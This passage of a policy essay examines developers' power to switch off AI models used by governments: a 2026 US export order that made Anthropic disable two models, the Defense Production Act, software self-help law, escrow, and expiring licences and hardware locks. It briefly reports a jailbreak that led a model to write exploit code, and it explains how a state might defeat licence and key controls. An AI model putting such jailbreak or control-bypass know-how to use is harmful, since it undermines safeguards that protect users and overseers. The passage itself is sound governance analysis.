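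Besides providing coverage, a substitute has to carry enough traffic and work with terminals small enough for a drone. Nineteen months after those talks, a speed limit on Starshield could still make Ukrainian missions fail, and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) again discussed alternatives. Ukraine had known about the danger since 2022, but a customer that understands its dependence may still be unable to end it if the only supplier of comparable size took years to build its network.

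### What carries over to AI models

A satellite terminal needs the network to send every message, so the network's operator can always cut it off remotely. A developer can do much the same to a model running on the developer's servers, but not to an air-gapped copy, and an army can't keep a copy of Starlink on its own premises. Michael's warning about a shut-off during combat would have been reasonable if Claude had worked like Starlink.

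Developers can unintentionally make a military customer more dependent on them, as Ukraine is on Starlink. OpenAI does this by deploying only through the cloud. If a drone took its instructions from a cloud model over a satellite link, either the model's operator or the network's could stop it. The danger is greatest when the model's answer has to arrive within seconds, because an interceptor that loses its connection misses its target. An intelligence analyst who loses a model can go back to reading reports.

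SpaceX can limit terminals by location and speed, so it could exclude the Crimean coast. The developer of a hosted model can sometimes be more precise and block a single project.

Replacing a model is also easier than replacing a satellite network. The Pentagon had several other developers to choose from when it dropped Claude, but an ally that used an American model through a Pentagon contract might not. Like Ukraine, the ally could lose the service because of a dispute between Washington and either the developer or the ally itself, and have no contract with the company that could restore it.

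## When a government orders a developer to stop or to keep supplying

It is still unclear who slowed Starshield in Ukraine. In June 2026 the US government openly ordered something similar for AI, and within hours Anthropic had switched off its two newest models worldwide. Anthropic objected to the order and had no complaint against the customers it cut off. A government with authority over a developer can therefore use the developer's ability to switch off models for its own purposes. It may also be able to make the developer keep supplying a customer that the developer wants to drop.

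### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their software as part of a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, from a copy Bloomberg had seen, that Anthropic would need a licence to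 give any of them access again and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firms HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), and Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's own statement gives no deadline. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers from the order, because Anthropic also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

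In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not describe the evidence. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

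The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities. This makes the order look excessive, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Foreign customers lost access to the models regardless of which side was right.

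### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the approved organisations were American.

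Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

Customers got back a slightly different Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

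HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the government may work better for a company than suing it. This is probably good advice for a developer that wants its product back on sale quickly. But a foreign ministry's access to the service may then depend on a negotiation in which the ministry has no part.

### Whether foreign governments lost service

The order applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, as Axios reported that day. Anthropic closed both models to everyone, so any foreign agency using them through Anthropic's service lost access that night. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that government users in allied countries lost access without warning, but does not name any. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few ministries can have come to depend on it.

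Britain probably lost access to models it was already using. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had received both models before their release. The previous weekend, the British government had asked the White House to exempt it from the ban and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

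Chatham House writes that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still discussing terms before the order, and that a source there said access was not yet confirmed. The EU most likely lost only the prospect of access, which is frustrating for a cybersecurity agency but much less dangerous than losing a tool it relies on.

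Some allies still struggled to get access after Washington lifted the controls. The British institute did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release, and ENISA still did not have it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The French and Singaporean governments drew different conclusions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the country would secure its access against further US restrictions. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered more calmly that frontier models were "helpful for specific use cases".

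Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that nobody should read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). This seems right, since the order covered every country and followed a report about a security flaw. But a ministry that runs ambulances on a model needs to know whether the model could stop, even if nobody intends harm. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

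### Why lawyers called it a first

US export controls cover certain technical information as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague there is treated as exporting it to that colleague's country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a Just Security commentary published that month, describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

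According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Its earlier controls covered chips and, briefly, model weights. A foreign company that downloads the weights receives the technology itself, while one that sends questions to a model in a Virginia data centre receives only answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside its controls in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

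Lutnick also used a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Even a hospital in Norway needed one.

The order was not plainly unlawful. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible claim to control the weights, and perhaps also dangerous answers such as code for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use was harder to justify, unless Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers.

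Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Now that Lutnick has withdrawn the controls, a court may never decide whether they were lawful. The department can still pull back access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

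### Why ordinary continuity plans did not cover it

Continuity plans usually prepare for a supplier's failure, such as a power cut, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that existing plans had not addressed a legally required withdrawal that the supplier cannot fix. Suppose a foreign health ministry had used Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud to sort emergency calls, with a backup data centre in a second country. On 12 June it would have lost the model in both places at once.

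The ministry's contract would have given it little protection, because Anthropic's usual 30 days' notice does not apply when the law forbids the service. A stricter contract would have had the same weakness. Google and Amazon reportedly promised never to suspend Israel's service, but as American companies they would still have to obey a valid US order. At best, Israel might claim damages afterwards.

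A second supplier helps less if the same government can restrict it too. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Customers could still use older models from either company, which is probably why the episode did little visible damage. An order covering all of a developer's models would be much more serious.

The next order could also cut off only foreign users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. This could let American customers keep access if the government imposed similar controls again. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with foreign ones, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. If only foreigners lost access, the government would face less pressure at home to restore it.

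### The prosecutor's email account

A government can make a supplier cut someone off without sending the supplier an order. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions applied to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally need permission to provide services to a person under such sanctions.

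In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

These versions of events conflict less than they appear to, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its Microsoft services. It remains unclear whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so after talking to the company. Either way, American sanctions deprived an international court official of a tool he used for his work, and this did not require Microsoft to disapprove of him. Sanctions on the whole court would have done far more damage, because its staff relied on Microsoft's software every day.

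The court later decided to reduce this dependence. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns. Moving an institution's documents and email takes work, but good substitutes for office software exist. A court that used a frontier model to search millions of pages of evidence would have fewer alternatives outside the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its developers' models too.

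Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers two weeks before the Associated Press report. Brad Smith promised that if any government ordered the company to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would promptly contest the order, including in court. Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could continue the service if necessary.

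This promise is useful because few ministries could challenge an American order as effectively as Microsoft could. But a company that sues normally has to obey the order until a judge suspends it, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes. The promise covers orders to suspend cloud operations, so it might not help an individual official placed under sanctions, as Khan was. The Swiss copies may be more useful than the lawsuit if the partners have practised running the service without Microsoft.

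### The power to compel supply

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to perform them before its other work. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to have its orders for parts and materials filled first. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

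In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the law to make natural gas companies keep selling to a utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. The companies had wanted to stop because they feared that the utility could not pay.

The law also affects foreign customers, because it protects a company from liability for delays that result from obeying an order. If the Pentagon needed much more of a developer's computing capacity, the developer might have to slow or postpone its service to other governments, and those governments would probably have no claim against it.

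In his February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act as an alternative to the supply chain risk designation. Amodei responded publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Hegseth then chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions.

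### Whether the law could remove a developer's restrictions

The answer depends on what the government orders. The government could most easily defend an order to keep supplying the same model on the same terms, because it would resemble the order to the gas companies. Such an order would also directly override a shut-off right, because the government could make a developer continue even after it gave the Pentagon notice that it was ending the contract.

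An order to supply the same model without its usage policy would be more legally doubtful. The law's implementing regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the supplier does not supply the product ordered. Anthropic could argue that it had never sold Claude to anyone without its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

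The government would answer that the software is identical and only the contract changes. Judge Lin's finding that the restrictions on military systems were purely contractual would support this argument, because Anthropic would not have to alter the model. The government could add that Anthropic had already relaxed many of its terms for the military, and that the Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order it would otherwise be free to reject. The government would have a reasonable chance of winning, though the text of the law does not settle the point.

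An order to train a new Claude without its refusals would be the hardest to justify. The law mainly lets the government go ahead of other buyers for things a company already provides, and a retrained model is arguably a different product. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, after the FBI used another statute to obtain an order requiring the company to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that the government could not force its engineers to do the work and that code is a form of speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so the courts never settled either argument.

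Anthropic's free speech claim might be stronger than Apple's, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. Courts also often expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great political importance, and Congress did not have the values of language models in mind when it passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. But judges tend to defer to the president on military needs, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

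Compulsion works better for a model that the Pentagon has already tested than for one that an unwilling developer has yet to build. If the government really feared that Anthropic would hide a flaw in a new version of Claude, it would be taking a large risk by forcing the company to train a model for weapons.

The law applies to national defence, which it defines broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A welfare office could hardly use it to keep a model that drafts letters. The Department of Homeland Security might be able to use it to keep a model that analyses phone-location records, which is one of the cases where a developer would have most reason to stop supplying it.

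### How government orders weaken the case for a shut-off right

Suppose Anthropic signed a contract with an allied health ministry and gave up its right to shut off the model. The ministry would no longer have to worry that the company's executives might end the service over a political disagreement. It would still face the risk of an order like the one in June, because the US government could order Anthropic to switch off the model as long as Anthropic was able to, whatever the contract said. Running a copy of the model on the ministry's own computers would largely remove that ability.

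A developer's good intentions therefore do not guarantee a foreign government continued access. Anthropic publishes the rules under which it may suspend a customer, but Lutnick published no criteria, and the allies who lost access had broken no rule. Even a well-meaning developer might not resist every order. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block models that outside testers found too dangerous. Anthropic objected mainly to the lack of evidence and a fair process.

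The argument that elected officials should control military technology does not help foreign customers either. American voters can punish an administration that withdraws a model recklessly, but French voters cannot remove the American president or Anthropic's board, even though French hospitals might depend on the decisions of both.

When the customer is the developer's own government, the right to switch off a model is least reliable if that government is determined to misuse it. If a developer ended its contract because an agency was conducting forbidden surveillance, officials might order it to keep supplying the model, and its executives would have to decide whether to risk prosecution. The right would still have some value, because the government would have to issue an order that the developer could challenge in court. But the public might not hear of the order. The Commerce Department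 did not publish its June letter, and people learned of it within hours largely because Anthropic announced it. If the government classified an order to keep supplying a model, the developer might not be free to announce it.

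## Conditions that could make a shut-off right safer

The harm a shut-off right can do depends largely on its terms. A developer that is allowed to stop service at any moment over a suspected breach is more dangerous to its customers than one that must first warn them or persuade a neutral party. American lawyers debated such terms in the 1990s, after the software firm Logisticon switched off software that the cosmetics company Revlon was using.

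### How Logisticon stopped two warehouses

Logisticon was developing inventory software for Revlon's warehouses in Arizona and New Jersey. Revlon said the software had never worked properly. On 9 October 1990, it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the bugs. Early in the morning a week later, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Two distribution centres stopped for three days and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990).

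Revlon and Logisticon were arguing over a $180,000 bill, and Revlon said the shutdown had held up as much as $60 million in goods, according to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) gives a lower figure of $20 million in delayed deliveries, still more than a hundred times the bill. Logisticon's president told Revlon he had been "forced into using the only leverage available". Revlon called the shutdown extortion and sued. The companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided who was right.

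Lawyers call this kind of action electronic self-help, because the supplier enforces its rights without going to court. In other cases of the time, a federal court in Minnesota upheld a shutdown that the contract had authorised, while one in Oklahoma stopped a supplier from using a disabling device it had hidden from its customer.

Gitter thought the law should forbid self-help, where a supplier disables its software without going to court, in most disputes, because the damage can far exceed the amount at stake and spread to uninvolved businesses. He saw a better case for it when a small supplier faces a customer rich enough to drag out a lawsuit. An AI developer in dispute with a government is in a similar position, but a shutdown may harm patients or soldiers rather than a commercial customer.

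### What Virginia requires before a shutdown

An early draft of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for US states, allowed a supplier to disable software after 15 days' notice. ACC, an association of company lawyers, warned that a customer might not be able to brief its lawyers and get a court hearing in that time. Virginia, one of two states to adopt the law, requires 45 days' notice.

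Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a supplier may shut off a business customer's software only if the customer has agreed separately to the shutdown term. The supplier must first write to a person the customer has named, describe the breach, and say whom to contact about it. Even after 45 days, it may not act if it has reason to know that the shutdown will seriously harm public health or safety, or do grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders. A court must promptly consider a request to block the shutdown, and can also order the customer to stop misusing the software. The parties cannot waive these protections in advance. Maryland Commercial Law also requires the supplier to give the customer a chance to fix the breach.

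The ban on shutdowns that endanger the public has no exceptions, however badly the customer behaves. It would protect an ambulance service that ran on Claude, but also an agency that searched citizens' phone-location records on the same system as its ambulance dispatch. A dishonest agency would therefore have a reason to keep the two together. The court's power to stop misuse partly makes up for this, if the developer can get to court in time.

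UCITA had little success elsewhere. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents, according to Wiggin's *Recent Amendments to the Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2003). The commissioners rewrote the model law to ban electronic self-help altogether, then dropped their support for the law on 31 July 2003, according to LawJournalNewsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003). In 2010 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommended requiring suppliers to get a court order before disabling software. None of this governs a federal agency's purchases, which follow federal law, but a developer and an agency could write similar terms into their contract.

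### Notice and a wind-down period

The right length for a wind-down period depends on what the model is used for. An office that drafts letters might need a week, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and took longer.

A 2012 treaty on lending against satellites offers a precedent for protecting public services from a sudden shut-off. If a satellite operator defaults on its loan, the lender may normally take control of the satellite. But if the satellite carries a registered public service, such as air navigation, the lender must give notice and wait three to six months before interrupting the service. During that time, the lender, the operator and the service provider must look for a way to keep it going. The provider loses this protection if it breaks its contract with the operator. The treaty has not yet received the ten ratifications it needs to take effect, so it is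 more useful as a model than as evidence of how such a rule works.

The treaty protects a service provider that did nothing wrong. An AI contract could do the same by giving the benefits office a six-month wind-down and immediately cutting off the analysts who ran the location search. If the analysts also got a wind-down, they would have time to finish their work. A chance to fix the breach helps when an official has misread the usage policy, but it does little for people whose names are already on the analysts' list, even if the analysts promise not to make another.

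### Suspending one use or one office

The developer can limit the damage by stopping only the disputed work, as Microsoft tried to do when it closed particular Israeli military accounts. The contract could require the agency to run each project in a separate account and state the project's purpose, so that the developer could shut off one project, such as a location search, without stopping the others.

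A dishonest agency could describe the search as a check on data quality, or restart it in another office's account. The developer might also misjudge what else depends on the account. Shin Bet's trouble with its call recordings shows that closing an account can make another agency's files inaccessible. A useful rule in the Code of Virginia, *Electronic regulation of performance*, allows suppliers to build automatic limits into software but gives them no authority to block customers from their own information.

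Under the same section, a supplier may include a control that stops the customer from doing what the contract forbids, if the contract allows such a control, but may not use it to penalize a breach. So a filter could block the location search, but closing the whole account because somebody had tried the search would require notice and the other safeguards.

Some users will need the service during a suspension. New Jersey faced a similar problem with lenders that remotely disable cars when borrowers miss payments. It forbids lenders to disable a moving car and requires them to let the borrower use the car for 48 hours after disabling it. An AI contract could likewise let an agency finish an operation already under way. It could also require officials to record each use of this exception and justify it afterwards, to stop them from calling every project an emergency.

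### A neutral arbiter with security clearance

A small panel of arbiters could decide whether a suspected violation is real, so that neither the developer nor the agency judges its own case. The two sides would appoint the panel when they signed the contract. Its members would have security clearances, so they could read legal memos, warrants and prompts that the developer may never see. If the agency's analysts were looking for a kidnapped child under a valid warrant, the panel could confirm this in an afternoon and let the search continue.

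The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a partial precedent. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outside lawyers with clearances to advise it. Gitter favoured arbitration for software disputes because it is usually cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, but he warned that the parties cannot appeal and may be unable to get a temporary order while the case is pending. An AI contract would need to let the panel order a temporary suspension within a day or two, because otherwise the analysts could finish their list before the hearing.

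The government would still have considerable influence over the panel, since it grants the clearances and could withhold records. A federal agency also has to consult the attorney general and issue guidance on binding arbitration before using it. A panel can hear only disputes that somebody brings to it, so it would not help a developer that never learned of the search.

Another option is to let a public body, instead of the developer, cancel an AI system's permission to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person, with a "legal kill switch" to end the agent's authority. This could work well for agents that deal with banks or other outside organisations, because those organisations could refuse an agent whose registration had ended. It would do little to stop analysts from using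 an agent to search records on their own agency's computers, because the agency could leave out the registration check.

### Copies held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits the model's weights and the software needed to run them with a third party. The third party gives them to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer going bankrupt or withdrawing the model without proper notice. This protects a customer such as a hospital from suddenly losing the model.

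A copy of the weights is of little use without the chips and skilled staff to run them. The agency would have to rehearse switching to the copy, and the third party would need a new copy each time the developer released a version the agency used. Each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable possessions. If the customer is foreign, the US government might forbid the third party from releasing the weights when the customer needs them.

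The release terms also determine whether the developer still has a shut-off right. If the agency receives the weights whenever service stops, a developer that suspends service over illegal surveillance gives the agency a permanent copy of the model. The contract would have to specify that, once an arbiter has confirmed a violation, the agency receives no copy or may use it only for essential services. But such limits are very hard to enforce once the agency has the weights on its own machines.

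### Version pinning

A right to pin a version lets a customer stay on a model it has tested until it chooses to move. Together with a right to return to the previous version, this protects the customer if the developer trains new refusals into an update, the danger the D.C. Circuit described. If a new Claude refused questions about chemical weapons, a defence unit could go back to the old one the same day.

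On the developer's own servers, pinning works only if the developer keeps the old model running, which costs money and occupies chips. A pinned model also keeps its flaws, including any jailbreak that attackers discover later. Pinning doesn't protect a customer whose account is closed, because the customer loses the pinned version too.

### Several interchangeable suppliers

A government with a second model can recover from a shut-off as Revlon did. Revlon's spokesman said its shutdown didn't empty any shop shelves, and the company had two other distribution centres that kept working. Wei and Shu suggest converting every model's output into a common format before it enters the rest of a military system, so that officials can replace one model without rebuilding everything around it. The state would keep the rules on human approval in its own software and plan a reduced service for times when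 no model is available.

Keeping a second supplier ready takes continuous work. Two models can respond differently to the same instruction, so the agency has to test both on its actual tasks, and again after every update. It also has to send the second supplier enough work to keep the connection working. An ally with several suppliers would still be exposed to a single order from Washington if all of them were American.

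A second supplier protects the government from one supplier's mistakes, but it also makes a shut-off less effective against misuse, because the analysts could run the location search on the second supplier's model. Competition helps the people on the list only if some of the competitors also refuse to run the search.

### Licences that expire and keys that stay locked

On an air-gapped network the developer cannot close an account, but it could build in a limit before delivery, most simply a licence that expires. The developer signs a small file naming the customer and an end date, using a secret key so that nobody else can produce a valid one. The model's software checks the file whenever it starts, and stops after the end date unless someone has carried in a new file on approved media. Ordinary business software has long worked this way. *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011) describes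 suppliers selling keys that reset the expiry clock.

A government that runs the machine can set back its clock or remove the expiry check. Encrypting the model's weights makes this harder, because the files are useless without a decryption key. When a server starts, its chip measures the software that is about to run and produces a signed report. A separate key server compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software. If the report matches, the key server sends the decryption key to a protected part of the chip's memory that the machine's administrators cannot normally read. To shut off the model, the developer stops approving new keys, and each copy fails at its next restart or when its current key expires.

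Some commercial chips can already produce such reports in a data centre. On an air-gapped network, however, the key server has to be inside the network, so whoever looks after it controls the switch. The developer could install a sealed device with a few months of keys, or a neutral custodian could run the server. Either way, the government controls the building, and a state with good engineers might extract the key from memory.

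Chips that check licences themselves would be harder to defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block checks the licence and controls part of the circuitry the chip needs to work. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, but they would be physically exposed. Another design puts a guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so agencies couldn't rely on them in contracts they sign now.

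Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. This would suit a government customer fairly well, because officials could break the seal in an emergency but would struggle to do so secretly. An outsider would need permission to inspect the seals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes offline licences and locked models, but as a way for governments to enforce a pause on training dangerous AI. An international agreement might provide for inspectors, whereas a company enforcing its usage policy would have to negotiate access for them.

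Virginia treats the expiry of a licence differently from a shutdown over a breach. A supplier may include an expiry date if the contract provides for it, is not liable for the loss when the software stops, and does not have to reverse the effect. A developer could use this to avoid the 45 days' notice. If it issued 30-day licences, it could let the next one lapse without alleging a breach, and the agency would face a possible shutdown every month. English judges have been less forgiving of time locks. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited (2000) 2 TCLR 453*, the Court of Appeal treated a lock that a supplier had put on its customer's system as a repudiation, a breach so serious that it entitles the other side to end the contract.

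### What a built-in switch costs

Attackers can use a switch too. In 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. Their dealer had fitted the cars with devices for disabling them when buyers missed payments. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) recounts that a former employee allegedly got in through a colleague's account, found a database of 1,100 customers and started working through it alphabetically. An enemy that stole a developer's signing keys, or bribed the person in charge of renewals, might not be able to reach an air-gapped model directly, but it could block the next renewal and wait for the model to shut off.

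Renewal can also fail when nobody intends it to. A submarine may be at sea when its licence expires, or a headquarters may be under attack and unable to receive the courier. The developer might be bankrupt, or under a government order not to issue keys to foreigners. Longer licences and a grace period reduce this risk, but they give a customer that is breaking the rules more time to continue. A grace period long enough for a submarine patrol would also give the analysts plenty of time for the location search.

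An emergency override would make a shut-off right safer. The customer could enter a code to keep the model running past the end date, and the device would permanently record that the code had been used. The switch would then expose misuse rather than stop it, which is probably as much as a government would accept. Even that might be too much for the United States, because under NSPM-11 agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which their personnel depend.

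### Recalling a defective model

A developer may also need to withdraw a model because it is faulty. Suppose a new version of Claude sometimes reversed the coordinates in target reports. Anthropic and the Pentagon would both want it out of service, and neither would have to accuse the other of anything. They could share test results openly and return to the previous version within hours, so the recall would need no further wind-down.

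A fault in the model may justify a faster shut-off than a violation would, because it puts every user of that version at risk. But the customer should normally decide when to switch the model off, since only the customer knows whether somebody is relying on it at that moment. If the model runs on the customer's own network, the customer already makes that decision, and the developer can only send a warning.

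Developers could abuse a recall right by describing an objection to a customer's conduct as a defect. Objections and defects can overlap. Amodei argued against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare partly on the grounds that it was not reliable enough, which is a claim about the product, but he did not propose recalling the model from its other military work. A contract could guard against disguised objections by requiring the developer to identify a fault that the customer can reproduce and to send the same warning to every customer using that version for a similar purpose. If the developer withdrew a model from one ministry but left it running for an identical task at another, it would have to explain why.

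California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". When shutting a model down, a developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This was much looser than Virginia's ban, because the developer could consider the disruption and still go ahead. The bill set no limit on disruption and did not require notice to the hospitals and power companies that might lose service. It covered only models under the developer's control, which would presumably exclude a copy on a government's own network, and it would not have applied where it conflicted with a federal contract. California's later law on advanced models, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

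The EU's AI Act deals with defects more directly, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think does not comply. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a sudden recall could be most dangerous.

Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would replace a model with a less capable one if it could not otherwise control the model's risks. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the idea would work in a government contract, because a user such as an ambulance service would much rather have an older model than an interruption in service.

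### When an immediate cut-off does less harm

A simple model, for illustration only, shows how these conditions affect the choice between an immediate cut-off and a wind-down. Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, *v* the daily harm it does, and *l* the daily harm from losing the service. Assume the agency needs *T* days to find a replacement and the wind-down lasts exactly that long.

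If the developer cuts off the agency immediately, any violation stops, but users go without the service for *T* days. The harm to them is *l* × *T*, where *l* is the harm per day. If the developer allows a wind-down of *T* days instead, users avoid that harm, but any violation continues. The expected harm is then *p* × *v* × *T*, where *p* is the probability that there is a violation and *v* is the harm it does per day. Since *T* cancels out, the immediate cut-off does less harm only if *p* × *v* is greater than *l*.

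The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units of harm. In both cases, the developer is 80% sure that an agency is running a forbidden location search. The search has its own account in one case and shares an account with ambulance dispatch in the other.

| | Search has its own account | Search shares an account with ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the violation is real (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
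| Daily harm of the violation (*v*) | 50 | 50 |
| Daily harm of losing service (*l*) | 5 | 200 |
| Expected daily harm of waiting (*p* × *v*) | 40 | 40 |
| Harm over 30 days from an immediate cut-off | 150 | 6,000 |
| Expected harm over 30 days from a wind-down | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Less harmful choice | Immediate cut-off | Wind-down |

With a separate account, the developer should act even if it is only slightly more than 10% sure. With a shared account, it should allow the wind-down even if it is certain, because *l* is larger than *v*. Separating the accounts or having a second supplier ready can change that result by reducing *l*, but better evidence cannot.

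The model leaves out deterrence. An agency that knows it will always get 30 more days has less reason to obey the rules, so an occasional immediate cut-off might prevent violations elsewhere. The model also assumes that the harm is the same each day. But the analysts might finish their list in two days, after which shutting off the AI would achieve very little, and restoring a service the next morning does not help people who died because an ambulance came late. A developer might reasonably give extra weight to irreversible harm, whether it comes from shutting off the AI or from leaving it running.

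The calculation also assumes that a cut-off ends the violation. If the analysts could immediately move half of the search to another model, the cut-off in the first example would prevent an expected daily harm of 20 rather than 40. That is still more than 5, so the developer should still act. But the agency would probably dispute all of these numbers, and on a classified network the developer would have little evidence to support its own.
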